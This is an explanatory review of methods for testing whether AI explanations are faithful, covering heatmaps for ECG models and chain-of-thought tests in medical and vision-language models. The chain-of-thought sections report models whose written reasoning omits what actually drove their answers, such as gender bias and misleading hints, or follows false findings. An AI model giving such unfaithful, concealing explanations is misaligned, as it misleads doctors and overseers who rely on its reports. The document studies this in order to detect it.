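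Removed features can be replaced with a constant, a blur or noise, and the choice also affects which attribution method scores best. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, scored more than 15 methods on one image classifier and found that their ranking on the deletion metric depended heavily on the replacement.

They also proved that this happens even for a linear model, where it is clear how the prediction is computed. Suppose the model's output is 2a + b, and the input has a = 1 and b = 5. Setting a to zero lowers the output by 2 and setting b to zero lowers it by 5, so the best ranking puts b first. If the test adds noise instead, the same amount of noise changes the output twice as much when added to a as when added to b, so the best ranking puts a first. Both rankings are correct, because the first reflects how much each feature contributed to the output and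 the second reflects how sensitive the output is to each feature.

Insertion rankings were more stable, but this was because about 80% of the insertion score built up while the images were still very unlike natural ones. Picard and colleagues suggest that the score mostly rewards methods for getting the model past these unnatural images quickly. None of the standard replacements they tested both removed information and kept the images natural, so they propose a replacement designed for each model, which improves the trade-off. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), which includes a reporting checklist, repeats the warning that both curves depend on the replacement value. A deletion score therefore means very little unless the replacement is reported with it.

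### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues' own solution was a procedure they call ROAR, for "remove and retrain". They compute a heatmap for every training and test image, replace the top-ranked fraction of pixels with the average colour, train new models from scratch on the edited training images, and measure their accuracy on the edited test images. Because the new models are trained on images edited in the same way, the edited test images resemble their training data.

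They checked this on artificial data with 16 features, only 4 of them informative, using the worst possible ranking, which put the uninformative features first. Without retraining, accuracy still fell quickly, which made this ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy held steady until 75% of the features had been removed and the informative ones began to be removed too. On photographs, the basic attribution methods they tested did no better than a random ranking under ROAR.

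However, ROAR tests a different model from the one being explained. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this, and *GANMEX* (2020) describes ROAR as more of an indicator of which features matter in the dataset. Suppose an ECG model detects atrial fibrillation purely from irregular RR intervals, and a heatmap shows this faithfully. Under ROAR, the new models train on recordings with a regular rhythm. They could learn to use missing P waves instead and do almost as well, so the heatmap would get a poor score despite being faithful. ROAR is a good way to test whether a feature is indispensable for a task, but it gives much weaker evidence about what a particular model used.

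ROAR is biased even as a test of the dataset. Song, Cha and Seo (2023) blurred existing heatmaps in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*. Blurring uses no information about the model, so it can't make a heatmap more informative about the model. Yet it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons. It also improved the score in 78 of 81 comparisons using ROAD (remove and debias), a variant meant to reduce such problems.

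This seems to happen because blurred maps remove solid blocks, which a model can't fill in from neighbouring pixels. When Song and colleagues removed a random half of the pixels from bird photographs, retrained models were still 71% accurate. When they removed one random rectangle of the same area, accuracy was 28%. Neither choice of pixels depended on the model. ECGs probably have the same problem, since at 500 samples per second, a single missing sample is easy to guess from the samples on either side.

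### Randomising the model

An easier check tests only whether the heatmap depends on the model at all. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and recomputed the heatmap each time. In a second test, they shuffled the training labels, trained a network to memorise the wrong labels, and compared its heatmaps with those of a properly trained network. If a heatmap hardly changes in either test, it can't explain what the network learned.

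The plain gradient, which measures how much the output would change if each input value changed slightly, passed the test. So did GradCAM, which scores broad regions using the network's last convolutional layer. Some popular methods failed, including Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative values as it traces the gradient back through the network. It produced nearly the same heatmap however many layers were random, and its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which outlines the objects in a picture without using a model.

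The failures were hard to spot by eye. With Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one, Adebayo and colleagues could still make out the shape of a bird after randomising several blocks of layers, even though the signs of the scores no longer correlated with the original map.

Passing the randomisation test doesn't show that a method explains the network's predictions. A method that used the network's weights to seed a random-number generator would pass because its maps would change completely after randomisation, even though they explain nothing. Failing isn't always conclusive either. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the result depends on the data. Guided Backpropagation passed on images containing two objects, only one of which determined the label.

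### Twelve methods on ECGs

In *Signal or noise*, Arends, van Amsterdam and colleagues (2026) ran several of these checks on ECG models. They tested whether attribution methods are clear, meaning that they point consistently to the same features, and sound, meaning that they reflect how the model decides.

Their dataset contained 873,710 ECGs from 192,257 patients at a Dutch hospital. The nine diagnostic classes were sinus rhythm (the normal rhythm), sinus bradycardia and tachycardia (slow and fast versions of it), atrial fibrillation, first-degree atrioventricular block, left and right bundle branch block, low QRS voltage, and left ventricular hypertrophy. For each class they trained ten networks that differed only in their random starting weights, 90 in all. The mean AUROC was above 0.95 for every class. (AUROC measures how well a model separates patients with a condition from those without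 it, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.)

Arends and colleagues used nearly all of the ECGs for training. They kept the evaluation sets small because heatmaps take far more computation than predictions, and the test set had 1,351 ECGs from 250 patients. The attribution findings therefore rest on many fewer patients than the full dataset contains.

They first compared the 12 methods. Methods with similar mathematics sometimes agreed closely. For example, GradientSHAP and a smoothed version of Integrated Gradients had a correlation of 0.96. Correlations between different families of methods were uniformly low, so two researchers who pick different methods could reach very different conclusions about the same network. The low correlations don't show that any method is wrong, because the methods measure different quantities.

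Arends and colleagues next compared heatmaps from the ten networks trained for the same diagnosis. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input, was the most consistent, with a mean correlation of 0.82. Guided GradCAM was the least consistent, at 0.29, and most methods fell between 0.41 and 0.65. The researchers count low consistency as a weakness, but they acknowledge that ten networks can reach the same diagnosis in different ways. A faithful method would then produce different heatmaps, so low consistency may sometimes reflect real differences between the networks.

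The last two experiments tested soundness. One randomised the weights of an atrial fibrillation network layer by layer. The other, a perturbation test, altered the top-ranked 1% of each recording 30 times, replacing each value with an interpolation from its neighbours plus random noise, and measured the AUROC again.

| Method | Correlation with original heatmap after full randomisation | AUROC after altering 30% of the input |
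|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | Did not reach zero | About 0.50 |
| Saliency (the plain gradient) | Did not reach zero | About 0.65 |
| DeepLiftSHAP, Gradient*Input | Near zero | About 0.65 |
| Guided Backpropagation | Did not reach zero | About 0.75 for most methods in this row and the next |
| DeepLift, Integrated Gradients (plain and smoothed), GradientSHAP, Shapley sampling, Guided GradCAM | Near zero | See above |
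| GradCAM | Near zero | 0.92 |

No method won overall. SmoothGrad came first for consistency and perturbation, but it was one of three methods whose heatmaps still somewhat resembled the original after the network had lost everything it had learned. These results may be connected, because if part of a SmoothGrad map just traces the shape of the ECG, that part will look the same for all ten networks. DeepLiftSHAP and Gradient*Input have the best combination of results in the table, but their lead over the middle group is modest.

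The noise may also have influenced the perturbation ranking. Picard and colleagues proved that, for a linear model, adding uniform noise makes Saliency and SmoothGrad the optimal methods on the deletion test. The proof doesn't apply directly here, because deep networks aren't linear and Arends and colleagues used a different kind of noise. But both methods ranked near the top, and repeating the test with a different replacement would show whether they still rank that high. A random ordering would also show how far AUROC falls from the noise alone.

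GradCAM's poor result is harder to dismiss. The bias that Song and colleagues found should have favoured the broad regions GradCAM highlights, but the networks still worked well without those regions. One possible reason is that GradCAM uses the last convolutional layer, and these networks repeatedly halve the time resolution before that layer. GradCAM may not have been able to pick out anything as narrow as a P wave.

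Each "ECG" in this experiment was a median beat, a single representative heartbeat computed from the ten-second recording. This removes the variation between beats, so the atrial fibrillation networks had no irregular RR intervals to use and must have relied on something within one beat, perhaps the missing P wave. The experiment therefore can't show whether any of the 12 methods would correctly identify a model's use of irregular rhythm, which is the claim in this report's opening example.

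Arends and colleagues conclude that attribution maps are exploratory tools and that users should run task-specific checks. An earlier ECG study by Storås, Mæland and colleagues, *Evaluating gradient-based explanation methods for neural network ECG analysis using heatmaps*, is consistent with this conclusion. It compared nine methods using both medical experts and perturbation, and found that none was consistently best, although some were clearly inferior.

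### Overlap with regions that experts mark

Many evaluations skip these experiments and compare the heatmap with a region an expert has marked. Common scores include the pointing game, which counts how often the highest-scoring point lands inside the marked region, and the Dice coefficient, which is twice the area of overlap divided by the sum of the two regions' areas. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods for Electrocardiogram* uses the pointing game and a localisation score alongside a degradation score.

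Overlap with the expert's annotation measures plausibility, because the expert knows about hearts but not how this model makes its predictions. Petsiuk and colleagues illustrated this with a photograph of a car on a road. If the classifier recognises the car partly from the road, a faithful heatmap highlights the road, but a score based on the car's outline penalises the heatmap for doing so.

Suppose that most of the atrial fibrillation recordings in a training set came from one machine, which adds a faint electrical hum. A model could learn to detect the hum instead of the arrhythmia. A faithful heatmap would then highlight the places where the hum was clearest, perhaps the flat stretches between beats, and a cardiologist would reject it. A broken method that always highlighted the area just before the QRS complex would overlap much better with the regions cardiologists consider relevant,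 because the P wave should be there. Filtering out the hum would show that the model depends on it, because the predicted probability would collapse. When a model uses a shortcut, experts should reject a faithful explanation, so a test based on their approval will favour methods that hide the shortcut.

In the ERASER results, the two kinds of score ranked explanation methods differently for one network that classified film reviews. Attention weights (the weights that a network assigns to words as it combines them) matched the words people had marked better than LIME, a method that fits a simple model to the network's behaviour around one input. The agreement scores were 0.417 for attention and 0.280 for LIME. LIME scored higher on comprehensiveness, at 0.187 against 0.129, so anyone choosing by human agreement would have chosen the method whose top-ranked words mattered less to the prediction.

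Saporta and colleagues published a well-known chest X-ray benchmark in 2022. *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions* reports that it compared seven methods across several network architectures, and that GradCAM performed best but all seven differed significantly from the human benchmark. This is a good reason not to use the heatmaps to show a doctor where the disease is. However, a poor match could mean either that the heatmap didn't show what the network used or that the network used something outside the marked region, so the benchmark doesn't establish whether any of the heatmaps, including GradCAM's, were faithful.

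*Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging* found this conflict on chest X-rays. GradCAM and XRAI produced focused heatmaps that looked good to the researchers. But when they revealed the image in the order each heatmap suggested and tracked the prediction, the two methods scored 0.594 and 0.610, below the 0.683 of a random mask. The paper concludes that readers should be cautious about the metric. That caution is justified because partly revealed images are unnatural, but the result is equally consistent with heatmaps that look good but don't show what the network used.

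Researchers still use overlap to validate ECG explanations. In *Validating the Clinical Utility of CineECG 3D Reconstructions through Cross-Modal Feature Attribution*, Dobiczek, Mozolewski and colleagues (2026) projected heatmaps from a 12-lead model onto a 3D picture of the heart's electrical activity. The projected heatmaps had a Dice overlap of 0.56 with experts' markings, compared with 0.47 for the ordinary heatmaps. Both scores are probably too high, because there were only 20 cases and the researchers chose the attribution method and settings that gave the highest Dice score on those same cases.

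Dobiczek and colleagues found that overlap was higher when the model and the experts disagreed about the diagnosis (0.57) than when they agreed (0.50). They suggest that the heatmap highlights the abnormality even when the model's final layer gets the answer wrong. With so few cases, the difference could be due to chance. If it is real, it weakens the case for using overlap as evidence of the model's reasoning, because the heatmaps looked more like the experts' reasoning when the model had reached a different conclusion.

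Overlap is more useful once other tests have shown that a heatmap is faithful. A low score then suggests that the model relies on something experts don't consider relevant. This could be something unrelated to disease, such as the hum, or a real sign of disease that experts haven't learned to look for. Telling the two apart requires new data, such as recordings from a different machine.

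## Testing whether the written reasoning drives the answer

Researchers test written reasoning in two ways. In an input-side test, they change the recording, image or question and check whether the explanation mentions what changed the answer. In a text-side test, they keep the input fixed, change the reasoning, and check whether the answer changes accordingly.

Suppose a model writes "The RR intervals are irregularly irregular" and then answers "atrial fibrillation". In an input-side test, a researcher makes the rhythm in the recording regular and asks again. If the answer changes, it depends on the rhythm, as the explanation implied. In a text-side test, she keeps the original recording, changes the sentence to "The RR intervals are regular", and has the model answer from there. If it now answers "sinus rhythm", the answer depends on the sentence.

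The two tests can give different results. The model might detect the irregular rhythm internally and base both the sentence and the diagnosis on that detection. Changing the recording would then change the answer, but editing the sentence would not. The sentence would still faithfully report what influenced the answer, even though the model never used the sentence to reach it. Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025) make this objection to text-side tests in *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*. They add that edited reasoning differs from what the model would normally write. Blanked-out recordings cause the same problem for heatmap tests.

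### Changing the input

Turpin and colleagues (2023) were among the first to document unfaithful explanations from language models. In their social-bias task, as Matton describes it, each question asked the model to choose between two people in an ambiguous situation. They added weak evidence that made one person a slightly more plausible choice, so a model could choose by stereotype and cite the evidence as its reason. They found explanations that masked social bias in this way.

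In a similar example from Matton, GPT-3.5 was asked to choose between two candidates for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman. Over 100 trials, it chose the woman 74% of the time, and its explanations cited skills, traits and age. With the genders swapped, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. None of the explanations mentioned gender.

That experiment only works if someone already suspects gender. Matton's method tests every concept in the question instead:

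1. A second language model, GPT-4o, lists the concepts in the question, such as a patient's vital signs. It then rewrites the question with one concept changed or removed.
2. The model under test answers each version 50 times. The concept's *causal effect* is how far the distribution of answers moves, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the distribution stays the same.
3. The concept's *explanation-implied effect* is the fraction of explanations that present it as a reason for the answer.
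4. Faithfulness is the correlation between the two effects across all the concepts in the question. A score near 1 means that the explanations cite the concepts that matter most and leave out those that don't.

Each question contains only a few concepts, so Matton also uses a statistical model that pools information across questions.

On 30 patient cases from medical licensing exams, GPT-3.5 scored 0.50, GPT-4o 0.34 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.30. The 90% credible intervals overlap too much to rank the models, running from 0.18 to 0.77 for GPT-3.5 and from 0.01 to 0.59 for Claude. All three models are now old.

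Individual cases are more informative. In one, a 19-year-old woman collapses at cheerleading practice, denies being underweight, and refuses fluids and meals. The question asks for the best long-term treatment. Removing her mental status on arrival changed Claude's answers more than removing any other concept, with an effect of 0.32, but Claude's explanations never mentioned it. Nearly all of them cited her vital signs and her refusal of treatment, which had effects of 0.07 and 0.10. Both of the cited details are in the question, so checking the explanations against it would not have revealed the problem.

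The score is harder to interpret when no concept matters much. GPT-4o scored 0.13 on the same case, but the effects Matton lists for it were only 0.02 to 0.04. Correlation ignores scale, so small differences between concepts can determine the score. Redundant evidence is also a problem, as it was for comprehensiveness. If two facts point to the same treatment, removing either one may not change the answer. Matton acknowledges that the method can fail when concepts are correlated.

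*Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) applies the same approach to photographs by erasing one object, such as a backpack, and measuring how much the answer probabilities shift. Across eight open vision-language models, explanations sometimes omitted the object when erasing it had a large effect and mentioned it when the effect was small. Explanations that the models wrote after answering tracked the shifts better than reasoning they wrote beforehand, so reasoning that comes before the answer is not necessarily more faithful.

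The experiment also shows how a scoring rule can hide failures. Under its simpler score, an explanation fails only if the model's top answer changes and the explanation omits the erased object. If the top answer changes for 5 images out of 100 and none of the explanations mention the object, the score is still 95%. The second score avoids this by correlating mentions with the size of the shift.

### Changing the reasoning

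In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham, Chen and colleagues developed the standard tests based on editing the written reasoning. They cut a chain of thought short, inserted a mistake, paraphrased it, or replaced all of it with dots, then looked at the model's answer.

Researchers asked a model what percentage of a population own at least four TVs, given that 30% own at least one and 24% of those own at least four. The model multiplied the two figures and correctly chose 7.2%. The researchers then had another model change 24% to 20% in the written reasoning. Continuing from there, the first model calculated 6%, which was not one of the options, and chose 4.67%, so its answer depended on the written reasoning.

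The text mattered much more on some tasks than on others. The chain of thought changed the final answer more than 60% of the time on algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. The model scored 96% on the easiest of those sets with or without a chain of thought, so it probably didn't need one there.

Written reasoning can be true even when the answer depends little on it. Lanham and colleagues point out that reasoning written after the model has effectively settled on an answer can still be faithful, although it has more ways to be unfaithful. By their measures, larger models wrote less faithful reasoning on most tasks, perhaps partly because they can answer more questions without writing out their reasoning.

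The other two edits tested whether the text helps for reasons a reader can't see. Replacing the text with dots gave the model the same extra computation but didn't improve accuracy. Paraphrasing the text left performance about the same, so the model wasn't relying on information hidden in the exact wording.

A text-side test can also mislead because reasoning often states the answer. Rahimiakbar and colleagues showed Qwen2.5-VL-7B a set of 50 images with cues endorsing a wrong option, and supplied the beginning of its response. When they supplied the reasoning it had written for the same image without cues, the model chose correctly 30 times. When they supplied only its earlier answer, it chose correctly 38 times. When they supplied the reasoning with the answer removed, it chose correctly once.

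The experiment shows that swapping one chain of thought for another may mainly test whether the model repeats a stated answer. The text that remained was mostly generic, so a detailed description of the image might still have helped.

### Editing one clinical detail

*Position, Not Provenance* (Bhowal, Mahanta and colleagues, 2026) introduces CoT-Mediate, a test that edits a model's written reasoning about medical images. The model under test is given a scan and a question, and writes its reasoning and an answer. GPT-4o-mini then changes one clinical detail in the reasoning, such as a side, a size, a diagnosis, or whether something is present. It also records the *implied answer*, the answer someone would give if they relied only on the edited text. The model under test then answers the question again with the edited reasoning.

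Suppose the question is "Is the mass in the right lung?" and the model's reasoning describes a mass in the right lower lobe. GPT-4o-mini changes "right" to "left" in the reasoning, so the implied answer is "no". If the model now answers "no", the outcome is *faithful mediation*. If it still answers "yes", the outcome is *decoupled*. Any other answer is *reactive-incoherent*.

A question is eligible only if the implied answer differs from the model's answer with the unedited reasoning. The Mediation Faithfulness Score (MFS) is then:

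MFS = faithful outcomes / eligible questions

Fixing the implied answer in advance is sensible because an edit might change a model's answer to one the edit doesn't imply. However, it made little difference in this experiment because most of the scored questions were yes/no questions, where a "yes" can only change to a "no". Nearly all the incoherent outcomes came from questions such as "hyperintense or hypointense?", where the software searched for a "yes" or "no" that a sensible response wouldn't contain.

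Bhowal and colleagues tested two small medical models, LLaVA-Med and MedGemma, each on 1,000 questions about X-rays, CT and MRI scans. Their main results cover the roughly 520 questions per model that had a fixed set of answers. They gave the models the edited text in two ways. *Re-prompting* labels it "Evidence" and tells the model to base its answer only on that evidence. *Prefix-forcing* puts it where the model's own reasoning would be, so the model only has to complete the answer.

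| Model | Delivery | Faithful (MFS) | Decoupled | Incoherent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Med | Re-prompting | 33.3% | 63.7% | 3.0% |
| LLaVA-Med | Prefix-forcing | 73.5% | 23.8% | 2.7% |
| MedGemma | Re-prompting | 55.9% | 44.1% | 0% |
| MedGemma | Prefix-forcing | 61.6% | 38.4% | 0% |

LLaVA-Med's answers seem mostly independent of its written reasoning when tested with re-prompting, but mostly dependent on it when tested with prefix-forcing. On questions eligible under both methods, the two methods' results differed by 39.8 percentage points for LLaVA-Med and 4.9 for MedGemma.

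This is probably because labelled evidence is presented as someone's claim, which the model can check against the scan. Under prefix-forcing, the finding is instead part of the text the model is continuing, and language models are trained to write continuations that fit the preceding text.

A second experiment supports this explanation for LLaVA-Med. Bhowal and colleagues removed the instruction to rely on the edited text and varied only the text's label. LLaVA-Med gave the answer implied by the text 34.3% of the time when the label was "Evidence" and 16.0% when it was "Your own earlier finding". Labeling the text as the model's own made LLaVA-Med less likely to follow it, although putting the text in the position of the model's own reasoning had made it much more likely to do so. MedGemma followed the text about equally often under both labels.

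Prefix-forcing is the better test of whether reasoning matters because it is closer to how the model normally produces an answer. Bhowal and colleagues also call the re-prompting score a lower bound on how much the model uses its reasoning, but this is less certain because the instruction to rely on the evidence can raise the score. Removing that instruction reduced MedGemma's rate of changed answers from 55.9% to 46.9%. The two prompts also differ in their instructions as well as the position of the text, since the prefix-forcing prompt tells the model to reason only from the image.

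In the controls, GPT-4o-mini reworded the reasoning without changing any clinical facts, and between 0.5% and 3.3% of answers changed, depending on the model and delivery method. The models were therefore responding to the edited facts and not just to new wording.

Bhowal and colleagues also replaced the scan with a plain grey image. The share of answers that changed rose slightly for LLaVA-Med, from 36.3% to 38.7%, and from 55.9% to 68.3% for MedGemma. The real scan had apparently kept some answers, especially MedGemma's, from following the edited text. The researchers ran this control only with re-prompting, so it doesn't show how much the image matters under prefix-forcing.

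The overall scores depend heavily on edits that reverse whether something is present. These edits were used in 285 of LLaVA-Med's 479 eligible questions under prefix-forcing, and the model followed 86.0% of them. Many of these edits come close to stating the answer. LLaVA-Med's reasoning averaged only 10.7 words, and one example reads "the cardiac silhouette appears to be enlarged in the image". If the question is whether the heart is enlarged, reversing that sentence also reverses the answer. Without the presence edits, the prefix-forced MFS falls to about 55% for LLaVA-Med and 52% for MedGemma.

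Both models were much worse at following edits that swapped left and right. With re-prompting, LLaVA-Med followed 3.4% of these edits and MedGemma followed 26.3%. With prefix-forcing, they followed 17.2% and 47.4%, respectively. Confusing left and right can lead to treatment on the wrong side of the body.

With prefix-forcing, MedGemma followed edits to density (38.5%) and location (42.1%) less often than edits to left and right, even though the paper describes left and right as the least-tracked attribute under every condition. The left-right results come from only 29 questions for LLaVA-Med and 38 for MedGemma.

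Some of the apparent failures may be errors by GPT-4o-mini, because no medical expert checked the implied answers. If the question is "Is there a mass?", moving the mass from right to left shouldn't change the answer. If GPT-4o-mini wrongly changed the implied answer to "no", a model that correctly answered "yes" again would count as decoupled.

### Hints that the explanation leaves out

One much-debated test of chain-of-thought faithfulness is to add a hint to a question, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is A." If the model switches to A, researchers check whether its reasoning mentions the professor. According to Zaman and Srivastava's *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), Chen and colleagues (2025) and others count the reasoning as unfaithful if the hint changed the answer and the reasoning doesn't mention it.

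Zaman and Srivastava argue that this confuses unfaithfulness with incompleteness. A model's computation is spread across many components, and a short text can't describe all of it. An explanation might accurately report some of the reasoning but leave out the hint.

When three small language models switched to the hinted answer, at least 80% of their explanations in every setting didn't mention the hint, which is the usual result. In another test of those explanations, replacing the reasoning with dots changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% of cases in one. The reasoning therefore affected some of the answers even though it omitted the hint.

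Zaman and Srivastava next argue from a metric called *faithful@k*, the probability that at least one of k sampled explanations mentions the hint. For Gemma 3 4B, *faithful@k* rose to nearly 90% with 16 samples when the hint came from a professor. They take this increase as a sign that the explanations were incomplete rather than truly unfaithful.

This argument is weak because faithful@k can't fall as k grows. If each explanation independently has a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance that at least one of 16 does is 89%. A doctor who reads one explanation would still miss the hint 87% of the time. Zaman and Srivastava point out that the metric hardly rose for hints hidden in metadata or formatting, but this could mean that the models almost never mention such hints.

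Their strongest evidence comes from causal mediation analysis, which separates the hint's direct effect on the answer from its effect through the reasoning. It compares the probability of the hinted answer under different combinations of question and reasoning:

- direct effect = p(hint, original reasoning) − p(no hint, original reasoning)
- indirect effect = p(no hint, reasoning written with the hint) − p(no hint, original reasoning)

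Suppose a model gives the hinted answer with probability 0.10 when it has no hint and uses its original reasoning. Adding the hint but keeping that reasoning raises the probability to 0.35, a direct effect of 0.25. Removing the hint but using the reasoning the model wrote after seeing it gives 0.40, an indirect effect of 0.30. The hint therefore affects the answer partly through the reasoning, whether or not the reasoning mentions it.

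With the professor hint, Zaman and Srivastava found an indirect effect for all three models on all three sets of questions. This is good evidence that the reasoning influenced the answers. But the models sometimes stated their answer within the reasoning, and Rahimiakbar and colleagues' experiment shows that a stated answer can strongly influence the final one. Part of the indirect effect may therefore come from the model repeating a statement like "the answer is A".

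Detecting mentions of the hint is also a problem. Zaman and Srivastava's LLM judge matched their own labels 80% of the time, but only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it detected only 31% of the real ones. They repeated two tests using only explanations that contained no words from the hint, and their conclusions held. One was the dots test, and the other makes the model unlearn individual reasoning steps and checks whether its answer changes.

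Zaman and Srivastava are right that omitting a hint doesn't make the rest of an explanation false. But an explanation can be unfaithful by omission, and leaving out the factor that changed the answer is a serious omission. If a model switches its diagnosis to atrial fibrillation because a note says that a senior cardiologist suspects it, and then cites only the RR intervals, a doctor might mistake the answer for an independent second opinion, which is misleading even if the sentence about the RR intervals also influenced the answer. Evaluations should therefore report how often explanations omit a hint separately from how much the answer depends on the written explanation.

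The omission rate also depends on which text someone reads. Many reasoning models write "thinking" text before they write the answer shown to the user. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) examined 10,506 cases in which 12 open-weight reasoning models followed a misleading hint. In 11.8% of them, neither the thinking text nor the answer text acknowledged the hint. Someone reading only the answer text would have missed more than half of the cases in which a hint had influenced the model.

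Balasubramanian and colleagues tested whether models' explanations mention hints in images, such as a thicker box around one of two objects when the question asked which object was closer to the camera. Models trained to reason by reinforcement learning mentioned visual hints less often than written ones, and the other models hardly ever mentioned either.

Some of the explanations contradicted themselves. One described a refrigerator as looking smaller and more distant than a door, then concluded that the refrigerator was closer. Readers could take such contradictions as a sign that something outside the stated reasoning influenced the answer, even if the explanation doesn't identify what that was.

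A model that mentions a misleading cue may still follow it. In the polygon experiment, Rahimiakbar and colleagues added a written hint endorsing the same wrong option as the misleading marks. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's wrong choices rose from 44 to 49 out of 50, but the number with explanations that mentioned neither cue fell from 40 to 6. Counting only unacknowledged errors would have shown a large improvement, even though the cues misled the model more often.

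Of the 49 explanations that became more open, 35 mentioned only the written hint and 8 mentioned the marks. An evaluation that accepts any acknowledgment would therefore overlook most of the omitted visual cues.

Rahimiakbar and colleagues also ran small tests on newer commercial models, with very different results. On one image task, GPT-6 Luna followed misleading cues in 19 of 22 cases and never mentioned them. On the polygons, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite followed them in 20 of 42 cases and mentioned them every time. On a task with recoloured photographs, Claude Haiku 5.5 followed them in only 2 of 49 cases. That is too few to show whether it usually acknowledges them, and the same limit applies to any model that rarely follows the cues.

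### Following a false description

A high MFS means that the answer follows the written reasoning, which may be wrong. In CoT-Mediate, GPT-4o-mini edited the reasoning while the scan stayed the same. If the model's original answer was correct and the edited reasoning implied the opposite, the edited reasoning must have misdescribed the scan in a way that mattered to the question.

Both models often followed these false descriptions. With re-prompting, the edited text reversed 86 of the 265 yes/no answers that LLaVA-Med had got right (32.5%) and 172 of MedGemma's 374 (46.0%). Some of these reversals happened because the prompt told the models to rely only on the text. But both models followed the text more often under prefix-forcing, which doesn't include that instruction.

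These errors raise the models' MFS. The score doesn't measure how often the models' own reasoning was true, so a model that always followed its reasoning would score 100% even if it invented every finding. Bhowal and colleagues built one phase of CoT-Mediate to check whether the original reasoning matches the scan and another to rate its clinical plausibility, but they ran neither for the published results.

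Conversely, a vision-language model can misdescribe an image and still answer correctly, as examples from Uppaal and colleagues show. The model may have reached those answers without using the false description, but only a text-side test could establish that.

Knowing whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning helps us decide how to treat a false finding. Suppose a model diagnoses atrial fibrillation and writes that the RR intervals are irregular, but measurement shows they are regular. If earlier tests showed that editing the model's written findings usually changes its diagnosis to match, the doctor has good reason to reject this diagnosis. If the diagnosis usually stayed the same in those tests, the error shows that the explanation is unreliable, but the diagnosis might still be right for reasons the model didn't state.

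## Checking inferences against published diagnostic criteria

An explanation can cite a true finding that influenced the answer and still rely on an inference from finding to diagnosis that no cardiologist would accept. Catching this error requires comparing the inference with the criteria cardiologists use. Xu and colleagues automated that comparison in the Deduction half of ECG_ReasonEval.

### What kind of inference a diagnosis is

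"Deduction" is a loose name for this step, because true premises guarantee a true conclusion in a deductive inference, and ECG findings seldom guarantee a disease. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011), physicians are said to reason mainly by abduction (inference to the best explanation), choosing the hypothesis that best explains the patient's symptoms.

*Abduction by Classification and Assembly* (Josephson, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 1986) describes the pattern of abductive inference: a hypothesis would explain the data if it were true, and no other hypothesis explains them as well, so the hypothesis is correct. For example, a cardiologist sees irregular RR intervals and no P waves in a recording. Atrial fibrillation would explain both. Atrial flutter could explain the irregular intervals, but it should also produce saw-tooth waves between the beats,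 and she sees none, so she diagnoses atrial fibrillation.

According to Josephson and colleagues, the strength of her conclusion depends on how good the hypothesis is by itself, how clearly it beats the alternatives, how thorough the search for alternatives was, and how serious a mistake would be. New evidence can also overturn her conclusion, whereas an extra premise can never overturn a deductive one. If a cleaner recording reveals saw-tooth waves, she should withdraw the diagnosis, even though the intervals are still irregular and the P waves are still missing.

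Clinicians use deduction to reason from a disease to its expected findings, not from findings to a disease. *Diagrammatization* (Lim, Cahaly and colleagues, 2023) describes four steps in diagnosis, using the example of a heart murmur, an abnormal sound heard through a stethoscope. The clinician observes the murmur, thinks of diseases that could cause it, works out what each disease should sound like and compares that with the murmur, and chooses the best fit. Aortic stenosis (a narrowed heart valve) should produce a murmur that gets louder and then fades between the two normal heart sounds. Hearing that pattern doesn't prove that the patient has aortic stenosis, because something else might produce it.

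Treating a tentative explanation as a general rule can do harm. Binney argues that early researchers on shaken baby syndrome tentatively proposed assault as a possible cause of unexplained bleeding in infants' heads and eyes. Some readers soon took this to mean that any infant with these signs had certainly been abused.

A measurement defines some ECG labels. For example, an accurate PR measurement of 240 milliseconds is enough to establish "prolonged PR interval," one of the possible answers in Xu and colleagues' form task. For most diseases, though, the right question is whether the findings support one diagnosis better than the alternatives. Xu and colleagues ask whether irregular RR intervals "necessarily imply" atrial fibrillation, but their method measures a weaker relationship than that.

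### From four websites to a score

Physicians can reach the same diagnosis by different routes. *Selecting clinical diagnoses* even recommends that experienced clinicians keep several strategies for narrowing down the possibilities, such as calculating probabilities or looking for the best explanation. A check that demanded one fixed chain of steps would therefore reject good reasoning. Xu and colleagues instead look up which published criteria an explanation most resembles:

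1. They list all the diagnostic labels in their test datasets and search four reference sites for articles on each one. The sites are the LITFL ECG Library, ECGPedia, Wikipedia and WikiEM, which covers emergency medicine.
2. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Pro extract the diagnostic criteria from each article. Each model does this twice, once by quoting the article and once by summarising it in a standard format, so an article can enter the database in four versions.
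3. They delete every explicit mention of the final diagnosis from the explanation under test.
4. Gemini's text-embedding model converts the remaining text into an *embedding*, a long list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings should get similar lists. The cosine of the angle between two lists measures how similar they are, and a cosine of 1 means that they point in the same direction.
5. They rank the database entries by similarity to the explanation and check whether the top entries carry the recording's true label.

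The score is Precision@k, the number of entries with the true label among the top k, divided by k.

One of Xu and colleagues' examples concerns incomplete right bundle branch block, the milder form of the conduction delay described earlier. A physician defined it by a QRS duration of 100 to 119 milliseconds and several details of wave shape. Of the five closest entries, the third was for the complete form and the other four were for the incomplete form. Precision@5 was therefore 0.8, and Precision@1 was 1.

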